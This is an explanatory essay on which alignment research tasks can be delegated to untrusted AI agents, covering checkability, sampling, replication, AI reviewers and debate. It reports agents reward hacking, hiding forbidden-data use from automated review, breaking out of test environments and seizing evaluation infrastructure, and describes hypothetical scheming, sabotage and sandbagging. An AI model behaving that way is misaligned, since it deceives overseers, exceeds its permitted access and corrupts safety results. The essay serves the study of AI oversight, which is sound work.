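# Which alignment research tasks can be safely delegated to untrusted AI models

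## What does it mean to delegate alignment research to a model that may not be trustworthy?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as making sure models "follow human intentions and adhere to human values". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* uses "alignment" more narrowly, to refer to a system's motives rather than its knowledge or morals. In this sense, an aligned system may try to do what its user wants but lack the ability, and a system that willingly runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

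AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic already give part of their alignment research to AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools. It can write and run code, search the web and work on a task for hours without a person involved at every step. Delegating alignment research means giving an agent part of the work and relying on what it produces. This is difficult because the agent is itself an AI system, and nobody has yet established that it is aligned.

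### Kinds of alignment research

Some experiments come down to a single number. In work on "weak-to-strong supervision", researchers let a weak model teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who must one day supervise systems cleverer than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores each teaching method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (best possible performance of the student − teacher's performance)

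If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that reaches 75% with the weak teacher has closed 15 of those 20 points, so the score is 0.75. This is a metric-scored task, meaning one whose success is judged by a numerical measure fixed in advance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such work "number go up" in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*.

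An interpretability experiment examines what happens inside a model rather than the answers it gives. A researcher might record the numbers that pass through the network while the model makes true and false statements, then test whether some pattern in those numbers separates the false statements from the true ones.

Building an evaluation means designing the test itself. For example, to measure deception, a researcher writes scenarios that pressure a model to lie and decides what counts as a lie. This work involves many small decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists some that come up when agents try to provoke bad behaviour in another model: which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to read the transcript and how to present the result.

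A literature review collects what earlier research has found. Each project in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) began with four "librarian agents", which wrote a survey of existing methods for a second group of agents to build on.

Some alignment research is mathematics. For example, one proposed form of oversight has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A formal proof might show that the honest side wins under stated assumptions, but it would not show that those assumptions hold for real systems and judges.

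The remaining category is open-ended theory. Carlsmith's examples include the first proposals for oversight by debate, attempts to define agency and intelligence, and accounts of how an AI system might come to threaten people. He calls such research conceptual when people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor proof settles it in time. Empirical alignment research makes claims that further experiments can test. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual work, although the people who run the experiments often do it now, and he thinks it is often the hardest part of their job.

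### Why laboratories want to delegate it

Few people do this work. Transformer gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold, but safety was still a small fraction of AI research.

People are also slow. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which a researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and then checks that the improvement holds in new situations without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent can repeat this loop day and night. They put the cost of one of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, counting only the use of the language model, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. In Anthropic's earlier study of weak-to-strong supervision, agents cost $22 an hour, which also included the cost of training models.

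Meanwhile, AI is speeding up the rest of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures running time and is weak evidence of how much the agents achieved. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects such a system to be able to work on alignment too, but warns that nobody can assume safety will keep pace with capability.

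Carlsmith's case for delegation is that if large numbers of fast AI researchers work on capabilities while only slow, scarce humans work on safety, the humans will run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to need little work. Developers could hold back capabilities instead, and Carlsmith wants them to, but he doubts that they can sustain a long global pause. Anthropic likewise presents automation as a way to let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls the use of AI in safety research the laboratories' main alignment strategy.

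### The alignment MVP and hand-off

In 2022 Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, borrowed the business term "minimum viable product" (MVP) for an AI system good enough to help align its more capable successors. By Carlsmith's standard, an alignment MVP must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Carlsmith argues for aiming at an alignment MVP because building one can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, meaning an aligned AI system far beyond human ability. Such a system would itself qualify as an alignment MVP. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP first and then finish the job with its help. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence alone. The argument does not guarantee that people can do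 either. It also loses much of its appeal if nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in building the MVP, a view that Carlsmith rejects but regards as open to dispute.

Humans can still supervise an alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes it from hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people may review every result or step in only when they see a problem.

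Bowkis and colleagues describe how one arrangement could gradually shift towards the other. In an early stage, agents optimise against metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models, while humans choose the targets and judge the evidence as a whole. Later, the agents also invent the metrics and research directions, and increasingly write the overall safety assessment, the combined judgement of how likely a new model is to be safe. Humans still review the work, much as a funding body reads its grant holders' reports, but the agents make most of the judgements on which the work depends.

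Laboratories do not publicly propose to hand alignment research over to AI entirely. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but one to use with caution, since people may be unable to trust its work. Amodei also repeats that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

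### What "untrusted" means

An untrusted model is capable enough to do harm, and nobody has established that its intentions are good, so people need other grounds for accepting its work. The term describes the available evidence, so it can apply to a model with good intentions. Similarly, a bank can require a second signature on a new cashier's transfers without accusing the cashier of anything. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were secretly working against their developers, but even if he was right, they could still be untrusted.

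A model that has behaved well so far may still be untrustworthy. Singh (2026) observes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious problem remains. The tests may also differ from the job. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks a chatbot's good conduct is very little evidence of how a more capable system would act when working much more independently.

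### How delegated research can go wrong

An agent can make an honest mistake that looks convincing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden disloyalty and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested may see the file name and realize it is in a test, which spoils the result. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Training may make such mistakes harder to find, because developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current models already produce false mathematical proofs that read well.

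An agent can also cheat to get a good score, which is known as reward hacking. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, one agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The score rose, but the experiment was meant to study learning from a weak teacher, which this method did not involve. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their agents and excluded the 2.4% (about 38 runs) in which they detected cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating the monitoring missed. Some of those agents had hidden a rule-breaking step, such as using forbidden benchmark data, to get their method past an automated review. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, trace this behaviour to training methods that produce models that pursue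 high scores, and add that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

The third danger is that the model is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective while appearing cooperative. A scheming model could sabotage research by deliberately making it flawed or misleading, or it could sandbag by deliberately performing below its ability. Suppose researchers ask it to test a new technique for detecting hidden objectives. To sabotage the work, the model might choose test cases on which the technique does badly and report that it is useless. To sandbag, it might run a fair test but withhold an improvement that would have made the technique work, so a reviewer would find no error in the report.

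Cheating and scheming can look alike from outside because both may involve concealment, but the deception serves different goals. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming so that a model can game an occasional score without being a schemer, while other authors reserve the word for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An agent that wants a high score has no particular reason to care which conclusion the researchers draw. Sabotage is generally more harmful if missed because, as Carlsmith points out, it is aimed specifically at undermining their safety efforts.

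### Harm through results and harm through actions

All of these failures can do harm through a wrong result that researchers believe and build on. In most sciences, later work would expose the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

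An agent can also do harm while it works, even if its result is good. It needs computers, permission to run code and often network access, and it can misuse all of these. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Christiano and Wiblin describe how agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their own evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Those two cases arose in cybersecurity tests, but an agent that runs alignment experiments needs many of the same tools.

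Checking the result does not protect against harm the model does while producing it. An agent could write a flawless mathematical proof and also copy passwords from the machine it was using. This danger is smaller in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of the model's decisions can do serious harm. In other settings it is a problem for AI control, the measures meant to keep the use of a model safe even if the model is trying to subvert them.

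### Output checks and process checks

People can decide whether to accept a piece of research through an output check, which examines the work itself, or a process check, which examines evidence about the system that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who knows the subject can check the output by working through the calculations, while someone who doesn't can check the process by asking who wrote the book and whether they have a record of careful work.

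For an AI agent's experiment, an output check might mean reading the code, rerunning the experiment, or trying the method on a held-out test that the agent could not see or optimise against. Chen and colleagues used such a test, and relied on the operating system rather than the agents' good behaviour to keep the data out of reach. A process check might draw on the model's conduct in other tasks where people can verify the answers, or on interpretability research on its internal workings. Researchers hope to learn from this how the model will behave on work that nobody can verify directly.

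People usually combine output checks and process checks without noticing. A scientist reading a colleague's paper has some reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and reads it with that in mind. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems. A scheming model may also distort the evidence people do collect, for example by behaving well in tests meant to show how it will behave elsewhere. He concludes that where process checks could fail in this way, output checks have to compensate.

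## What makes a piece of research checkable?

An output check works only if people can tell good research from bad by examining it, which they do much better in some fields than in others. Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people evaluate it: metric-scored tasks, normal science and conceptual research.

### Carlsmith's three grades

Tasks scored by a metric are the easiest to evaluate. Carlsmith's standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. For each word the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave that word a 50% chance scores about 0.69, and one that gave it 90% scores about 0.11. Lower is better, so nobody has to judge which model predicted the text more accurately. Researchers who work on making AI more capable have many measures like this. Some alignment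 researchers do too, for example when they try to reduce how often a model cheats on tests or flatters its users.

Normal science includes physics, biology and most of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research. Scientists in these fields ask whether someone ran an experiment well, how to interpret it, whether that interpretation fits the other data and what to try next. These questions are less precise than whether a number improved, but experts have still made clear progress and often reached agreement. Carlsmith thinks this is because scientists can run experiments and find out when they are wrong, and because they can use formal methods such as mathematical proof, which people have historically been fairly good at checking.

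Research is harder to check in fields that lack these tools. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments, so they have to fit their theories to existing data. Physicists struggle to settle disputes between theories that make no testable predictions, although mathematics still helps.

Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can assess it only by thinking and arguing. It includes philosophy, speculation about the long-term future and some political debates. Carlsmith accepts that thinking provides some evidence and that fields such as ethics have made progress. But people disagree much more widely and persistently in these fields than in the experimental sciences, so he is wary of relying on human judgement there.

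The comparison may make thinking look like a weaker method than it is. When people find a way to test a philosophical question, it usually becomes a scientific one, so the questions left in philosophy are the hardest to settle by any method. This makes little difference to delegation, because people still have very little to check an AI system's answers to them against.

A research question can also move from one grade to another. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were purely theoretical when first proposed.

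### An objection from ordinary science

In the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the experiments would not resolve the conflict, because each would give the same figure again. The reader attributed the conflict to one group of scientists making a false assumption about what they were measuring. A neurotransmitter can clear the gap between two cells before either cell reabsorbs it, so measuring how fast it clears does not show how fast cells reabsorb it. Someone has to think of that possibility before anyone can test it, and the reader expected some alignment experiments to contain the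 same kind of mistake.

Carlsmith agrees that normal science involves a lot of this thinking, but his grades describe the tools people have for evaluating a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If an AI system suggested that one of the neurotransmitter experiments had measured the wrong thing, biologists could probably design another experiment to find out. He makes the same point about Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a huge conceptual breakthrough but does not count as conceptual research in his sense because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

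The reader replied that this only helps when the AI raises the problem. Researchers can usually confirm a gap in an analysis once the AI points it out, but if the AI says the analysis looks fine, they cannot confirm that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, as long as the AI is not deliberately holding back, developers face much the same difficulty in getting good suggestions from AI in any science. That is a fair defence of his grades, but anyone who delegates experiments still has a practical problem, because further experiments can expose a false assumption only if someone suspects it or happens to run a test that depends on it.

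### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues classify individual tasks instead of whole kinds of research. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

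Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Few people could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues also put writing in this group. They think models write well because people can give reliable feedback on writing, so success at writing is weak evidence that models will also do well where human feedback is unreliable.

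Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they lacked evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Asking more physicists in 1880 would not have helped, because most of them shared the mistake. Adding reviewers helps much only if they make different errors.

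Researchers have made limited progress in getting AI to do hard fuzzy tasks well. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic focused its AI-assisted oversight research on these tasks for much of 2025 with little success. He is more hopeful about avoiding the need for such tasks, since researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. He suggests that in other areas they could write a detailed scoring guide, let AI agents optimise against it, and revise it until it becomes hard to game. This would give the agents a better-defined task, but someone would still have to judge whether the guide rewards the right things.

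### Is checking easier than producing?

Delegation saves the most work when a result is much easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example. Solving the puzzle takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Similarly, a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a user can soon see whether the site works.

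Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claims that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to evaluate than to produce. He explains why using bugs in code. People are not very good at finding every bug in a large program, but if someone points to a faulty line and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily. An AI assistant could therefore look for flaws and leave people to confirm them.

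Some early evidence suggests that model-written criticisms help people check work. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) describes an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws when a model gave them such criticisms. Leike found the result encouraging because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. However, the task was judging text summaries, which is much simpler than judging research.

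Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment ideas were as hard as inventing them, the field would be in trouble even without AI. Anyone with a good idea would struggle to convince others, who would more or less have to come up with it themselves. This is a good reason to think researchers can learn from each other, but that learning depends partly on colleagues trying to make themselves understood, which an untrusted model may not do.

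John Wentworth makes the most detailed case on the other side in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most of the goods in his house have faults he did not notice when he bought them but would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed desk and screen can make someone hold their neck at an awkward angle. They may not notice until their neck hurts, and even then the cause may not be obvious. Companies have little reason to fix faults that customers do not notice. He expects delegated alignment research to have hidden faults too, because the people who ask for it do not fully understand what they want or what to look for.

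Several people who replied to Wentworth thought he had answered the wrong claim. They argued that someone who could never make a chair can still tell whether it is comfortable, and that a refrigerator with a hidden fault shows that checking is difficult, not that building a better one would be easier. Their reply seems right about the household examples.

Wentworth has other examples that are harder to answer. Suppose he pays a contractor to write part of an app and wants to know that the code does what he intended and has no security holes. He could use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, but he says that writing the specification can take at least as much work as writing the program. A reviewer also has to deal with whatever methods the programmer chose, while the programmer can stick to methods they understand. The reviewer can ask for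 a simpler version of anything too complicated, but this does not help if they miss a flaw in code that looks simple.

Leike's examples fit cases where someone can point to a specific flaw or where any user of the product would notice a failure, while Wentworth's better fit cases where the reviewer has to establish that there is no serious flaw anywhere. Confirming one bug does not show that the rest of the program is sound, and Leike acknowledges that people might not find every problem even with an assistant. He also accepts that an AI system could have an incentive to propose alignment methods that look good to people but are fundamentally flawed, and he considers knowing when to trust the system one of the core difficulties.

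In safety research, reviewers who reject a good proposal waste some time and money, and the agent can produce another, but reviewers who accept a bad one may release a dangerous model. Wentworth argues that people cannot safely outsource the work of aligning a system if their survival depends on even one property that they cannot easily verify, such as the absence of strategic deception. This would be a problem even if checking the system were easier than building it. He still gives delegation a real chance of success, although he does not expect it to work in most cases.

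The two sides disagree least about conceptual research. In *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, janleike writes that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy, and that he is not sure it is always easier than producing the work. He is therefore less optimistic about AI's help with any part of alignment that requires philosophical progress.

### Five questions to ask about a result

A general rule about checking and producing cannot settle whether to accept a particular result. That depends on how people would check it and what they plan to do with it, which they can work out by asking five questions:

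1. Is there an answer that does not depend on the model?
2. Can people run the check without the model's help?
3. How much does the check cost compared with doing the work?
4. Does the check test the claim people will rely on, or a stand-in for it?
5. Does the answer arrive before anyone acts on the result?

Suppose an untrusted agent reports that a new training method reduces deception. The agent trained a small model with the method and tested it in 500 scenarios designed to elicit lies. The model lied in 5% of them, compared with 20% for a similar model trained in the usual way.

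Some of these scenarios have a clear answer that does not depend on the agent. If the small model sees a log showing that a program failed and then tells the user that it succeeded, anyone can compare the statement with the log. This shows that the statement was false, but not that it was deceptive, because the model might have misread the log. Other scenarios are less clear, for example if the model leaves out an important fact and reviewers disagree about whether that was deceptive. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty with planted ground truth, a property they build into a test model so that they know the right answer. They might train a model to conceal a particular secret and see whether the agent's scoring detects the concealment.

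People could run the check without the agent by rerunning the experiment, writing new scenarios and reading the model's answers themselves. In practice, they often use AI for much of this. *Alignment is not solved* describes Anthropic's automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to behave badly and a separate model judges the conversation. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. If one agent invents the training method, writes the scenarios and decides what counts as a lie, a single misunderstanding of deception could spoil all three. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes.

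How much effort checking takes depends on which part of the work people check. If the agent tried 200 versions of the method, researchers need to retrain only the best one, plus an ordinary model for comparison, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power of retraining them all. Reading all 500 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person nearly 42 hours. A random sample of 50 would take about four hours, but if one transcript in a hundred contained a subtle lie that the agent had overlooked, the sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of those transcripts.

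Some experiments are expensive to repeat even once. Carlsmith considers whether standard pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, might produce models that scheme. If it does, researchers might have to compare different forms of pre-training, which could quickly use a great deal of computing power.

The 500 scenarios are also a stand-in for the real question of whether a future, more powerful model will deceive its users. Bowkis and colleagues call such measures alignment proxies. Researchers depend on them because they cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. But a better score on the proxy does not guarantee a more honest model, because the new method might have taught the small model to behave well only when it detects a test.

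Anthropic encountered this problem while developing Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Alignment is not solved*, one training dataset made the model much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. Researchers removed the dataset, and the final model noticed evaluations less often and behaved better. Leike's best guess is that this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, but researchers had to examine the model's internals as well as its behavior to estimate the effect.

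Whether people find a mistake in time depends on how they use the result. If they apply the method only to other small research models, a mistake might waste a few weeks, and later experiments could reveal it. If they cite the result as a reason to release a powerful model, they will see how that model behaves in the world only after releasing it, when a mistake could already endanger people.

The same experiment can therefore support one claim much better than another. Researchers can establish that the method made a small model lie less in scenarios the agent had never seen, and they can do so with fairly little effort and before anything depends on the claim. They have no comparable test of whether the next frontier model will be honest. The experiment is some evidence that it will be, but a person or an AI system still has to judge how strong that evidence is.

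## Which forms of oversight carry over to research?

How thoroughly people need to check delegated research depends on how much harm one bad result can do. If the harm would be small, they can check a sample of the work and correct the agent as they go. Otherwise, they have to find mistakes before they do harm.

### The low-stakes setting

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines the low-stakes setting more exactly, as one where no small number of decisions matters much. Only the AI system's average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people.

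In this setting, people can sample the system's work, grade it and retrain the system on the grades, so they do not have to foresee every difficult situation before they use it. When the work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, L the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, below a constant multiple of

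ρ × L × √T

This limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, and the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The limit is useful only if ρ × L, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for some simple learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano still expects something similar to hold. His argument also assumes that people can grade decisions accurately. This is harder in research, where retraining may reward papers that merely look convincing. Christiano warns that many small changes can add up to a much worse situation if people do not understand any of them.

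### When research meets the condition

A single flawed experiment on small models seldom does harm, but many small flaws can. If an agent wrote hundreds of safety tests and left the hardest scenarios out of each one, the omissions together would make a model look safer than it is. A single flaw can do as much harm if it is in the result that persuades a laboratory to release a model.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a laboratory might argue that an AI research agent is in a low-stakes setting. Their hypothetical agent works in isolation for about 12 hours on research that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. They argue that effective sabotage would take several bad actions, and that continued training could keep bad actions so rare that one run would not contain enough of them for sabotage to succeed.

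Suppose a run consists of 100 actions and sabotage takes five bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad and they occur at random, about one run in 300 contains five or more. If 5% are bad, more than half of runs do. But a scheming model could save its bad actions for the run that matters most instead of spreading them at random. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

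Buhl and colleagues also add a check on the finished paper rather than relying on average quality. A version of the model trained as a checker would examine the paper several times, and developers would use it only if it passed every time. Claims that are true but subtly misleading might still get through. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind, and their version does not cover high-stakes settings, where retraining would come too late to prevent the harm.

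### What random checks can find

The simplest form of oversight is to pick some results at random and examine them closely. Suppose a fraction f of an agent's results are flawed, and a reviewer who examines a flawed result notices the problem with probability s. Each check then finds a flaw with probability fs, and the probability that k independent checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − fs)^k

If 5% of results are flawed and the reviewer notices 80% of flaws, 50 checks have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer notices only 10% of flaws, as might happen with fuzzy work, the chance falls to about 22%, and raising it back to 87% would take about 400 checks.

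Now suppose that only one result among 1,000 is flawed. A sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, so even the reviewer who notices 80% of flaws has a 4% chance of catching it. If the reviewer knew that a release decision depended on that result and examined it directly, the chance would be 80%.

Random checks therefore suit work with many flaws that reviewers can recognise. They give people an estimate of average quality and examples for retraining. They offer little protection against a rare flaw in a decisive result, so people need to check everything the decision relies on. If a safety decision rests on ten results out of 1,000, they should examine all ten, along with the code and data behind them. They also need to decide for themselves which ten matter because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, letting an agent pick the key papers means trusting its judgement about which ones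 are important.

The formula also assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice a flaw. A reviewer who notices 10% of flaws might have a 10% chance of noticing any given flaw, or might always notice one kind in ten and never notice the rest. In the second case, if an agent makes the same kind of mistake in 5% of its results, fifty checks would have only about a 9% chance of exposing it, and further checks could never raise that chance above 10%.

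### Repeating the work

In an independent replication, someone else repeats the work and compares the results. Rerunning the agent's code shows whether it produced the reported numbers, but also repeats any bug in the code. Writing new code from the agent's description can expose the bug. Neither approach will expose a false assumption in the experiment's design, like the one behind the conflicting neurotransmitter measurements, unless the person repeating the work questions it. An experiment that uses a different method is more likely to expose it, but usually takes more work.

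Comparing the agent's report with its records is a check that takes less effort. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested software that traces each number in a scientific report back to the results file and the run's log. The software flagged all 49 reports in which these sources disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three. A language model that read those 25 reports flagged 23, and a later review found its reasons sound for 21. The system was Dong's own, so the numbers need confirmation from others, but software that only checks whether records agree can't detect an error that appears in all of them.

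Reviewers who see only the finished paper have even less evidence. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a 2025 study of AI systems that carry out whole research projects, tested whether language models could detect four kinds of flaw, including test data leaking into training. The models did about as well as chance when they had only the paper, and much better when they also had the code and logs. People who delegate research should therefore ask for the full record of the work, and the computer system should write that record automatically, because an untrusted agent could falsify its own log.

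### Held-out tests

A held-out test can show that a result depends on the particular examples the agent worked with. Dong had a model write 1,080 short programs and gave it some of the tests they had to pass. Of these, 110 passed every visible test but failed hidden ones.

A held-out test works only if the agent cannot find out what is in it. Even a well-hidden test becomes less reliable with use, because an agent that keeps submitting work and seeing its score gradually learns what raises the score. The test must also measure the right thing. AI reviewers from three model families all missed 57 of Dong's 110 faulty programs. Two models later judged that in 44 of those cases the written instructions did not settle what the program should do. The hidden tests accepted only one answer where the instructions allowed several, so some of these "faults" may have been reasonable choices. Alignment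 research often lacks a precise specification too, and a held-out test of honesty can only be as good as its author's idea of honesty.

### Review by a weaker model

People cannot read everything that fast agents produce, so they use other models as reviewers. They can choose a weaker model that they have better reason to trust. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that less capable systems are less likely to be schemers. A trusted reviewer is unlikely to pass bad work on purpose, but it may not recognise bad work by a more capable model.

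In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, was no better at finding the errors than the same Claude model reviewing the work in a new session. The evidence is tentative because Song had to discard one set of reviews of uncertain origin and could not fully verify some of the others.

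Reviewers can also raise too many false alarms. In another of Dong's experiments, an AI reviewer read scientific programs eight times each. It flagged 88% of the faulty programs, but also 69% of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step of a problem did not solve the whole problem. When Dong described the task more clearly, the reviewer flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones.

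Even those improved rates could leave people with a lot of work. If 50 programs out of 1,000 were faulty, the reviewer would flag about 36 of them along with 342 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The true rates are uncertain because the benchmark Dong used contains errors.

AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts do no better. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that current models may be useful for suggesting comments to human reviewers but are not suitable for scoring or screening papers. The experiment tested only two models, on manuscripts from a single venue.

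### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A laboratory could use a stronger reviewer, perhaps another copy of the model that did the research. The copy would understand the work, but it would also have learned from the same text and human feedback. If the people who gave that feedback overlooked a kind of mistake, the model may have learned both to make it and to accept it when reviewing. A copy of a scheming model might also share its hidden objective and deliberately approve flawed work.

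Models from different companies can have similar blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

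These shared errors distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They worry that as errors become harder for humans to spot, people will rely more on AI reviewers that are increasingly likely to miss them too.

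Asking the same reviewer to look again helps less than one might expect. In Dong's test with short programs, one reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs and eight readings caught 30%. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program, eight would have caught about 60%. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48% but also flagged 36% of the correct programs.

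Adding a review by a different model can still help. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the author's own model found 43% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. People who choose a reviewer from another company should test it on planted errors first.

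### Breaking a question into parts

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One method, decomposition, divides a difficult question into easier ones. To assess a paper on deception, separate reviewers might check the code, the statistics and the choice of scenarios, and someone would then combine their answers.

Decomposition assumes that people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided. In alignment research, one part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Bowkis and colleagues note that experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

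Mistakes can also arise from how the parts fit together. A paper might define "deception" as any false statement in one section and as an intentional lie in another. Each section could pass its own review even though the conclusion depends on switching between the two meanings. Decomposition is also difficult for safety assessments, where the pieces of evidence are uncertain and depend on one another.

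### Debate

In a debate between two AI systems, each side has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, does not have to find them unaided. This assumes that both sides are trying to win and that the judge can tell which is right about the disputed point.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who were not experts in the scientific and technological topics discussed. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The gain from debate is real but modest, since guessing would be right half the time and the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with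 a false belief about the topic.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

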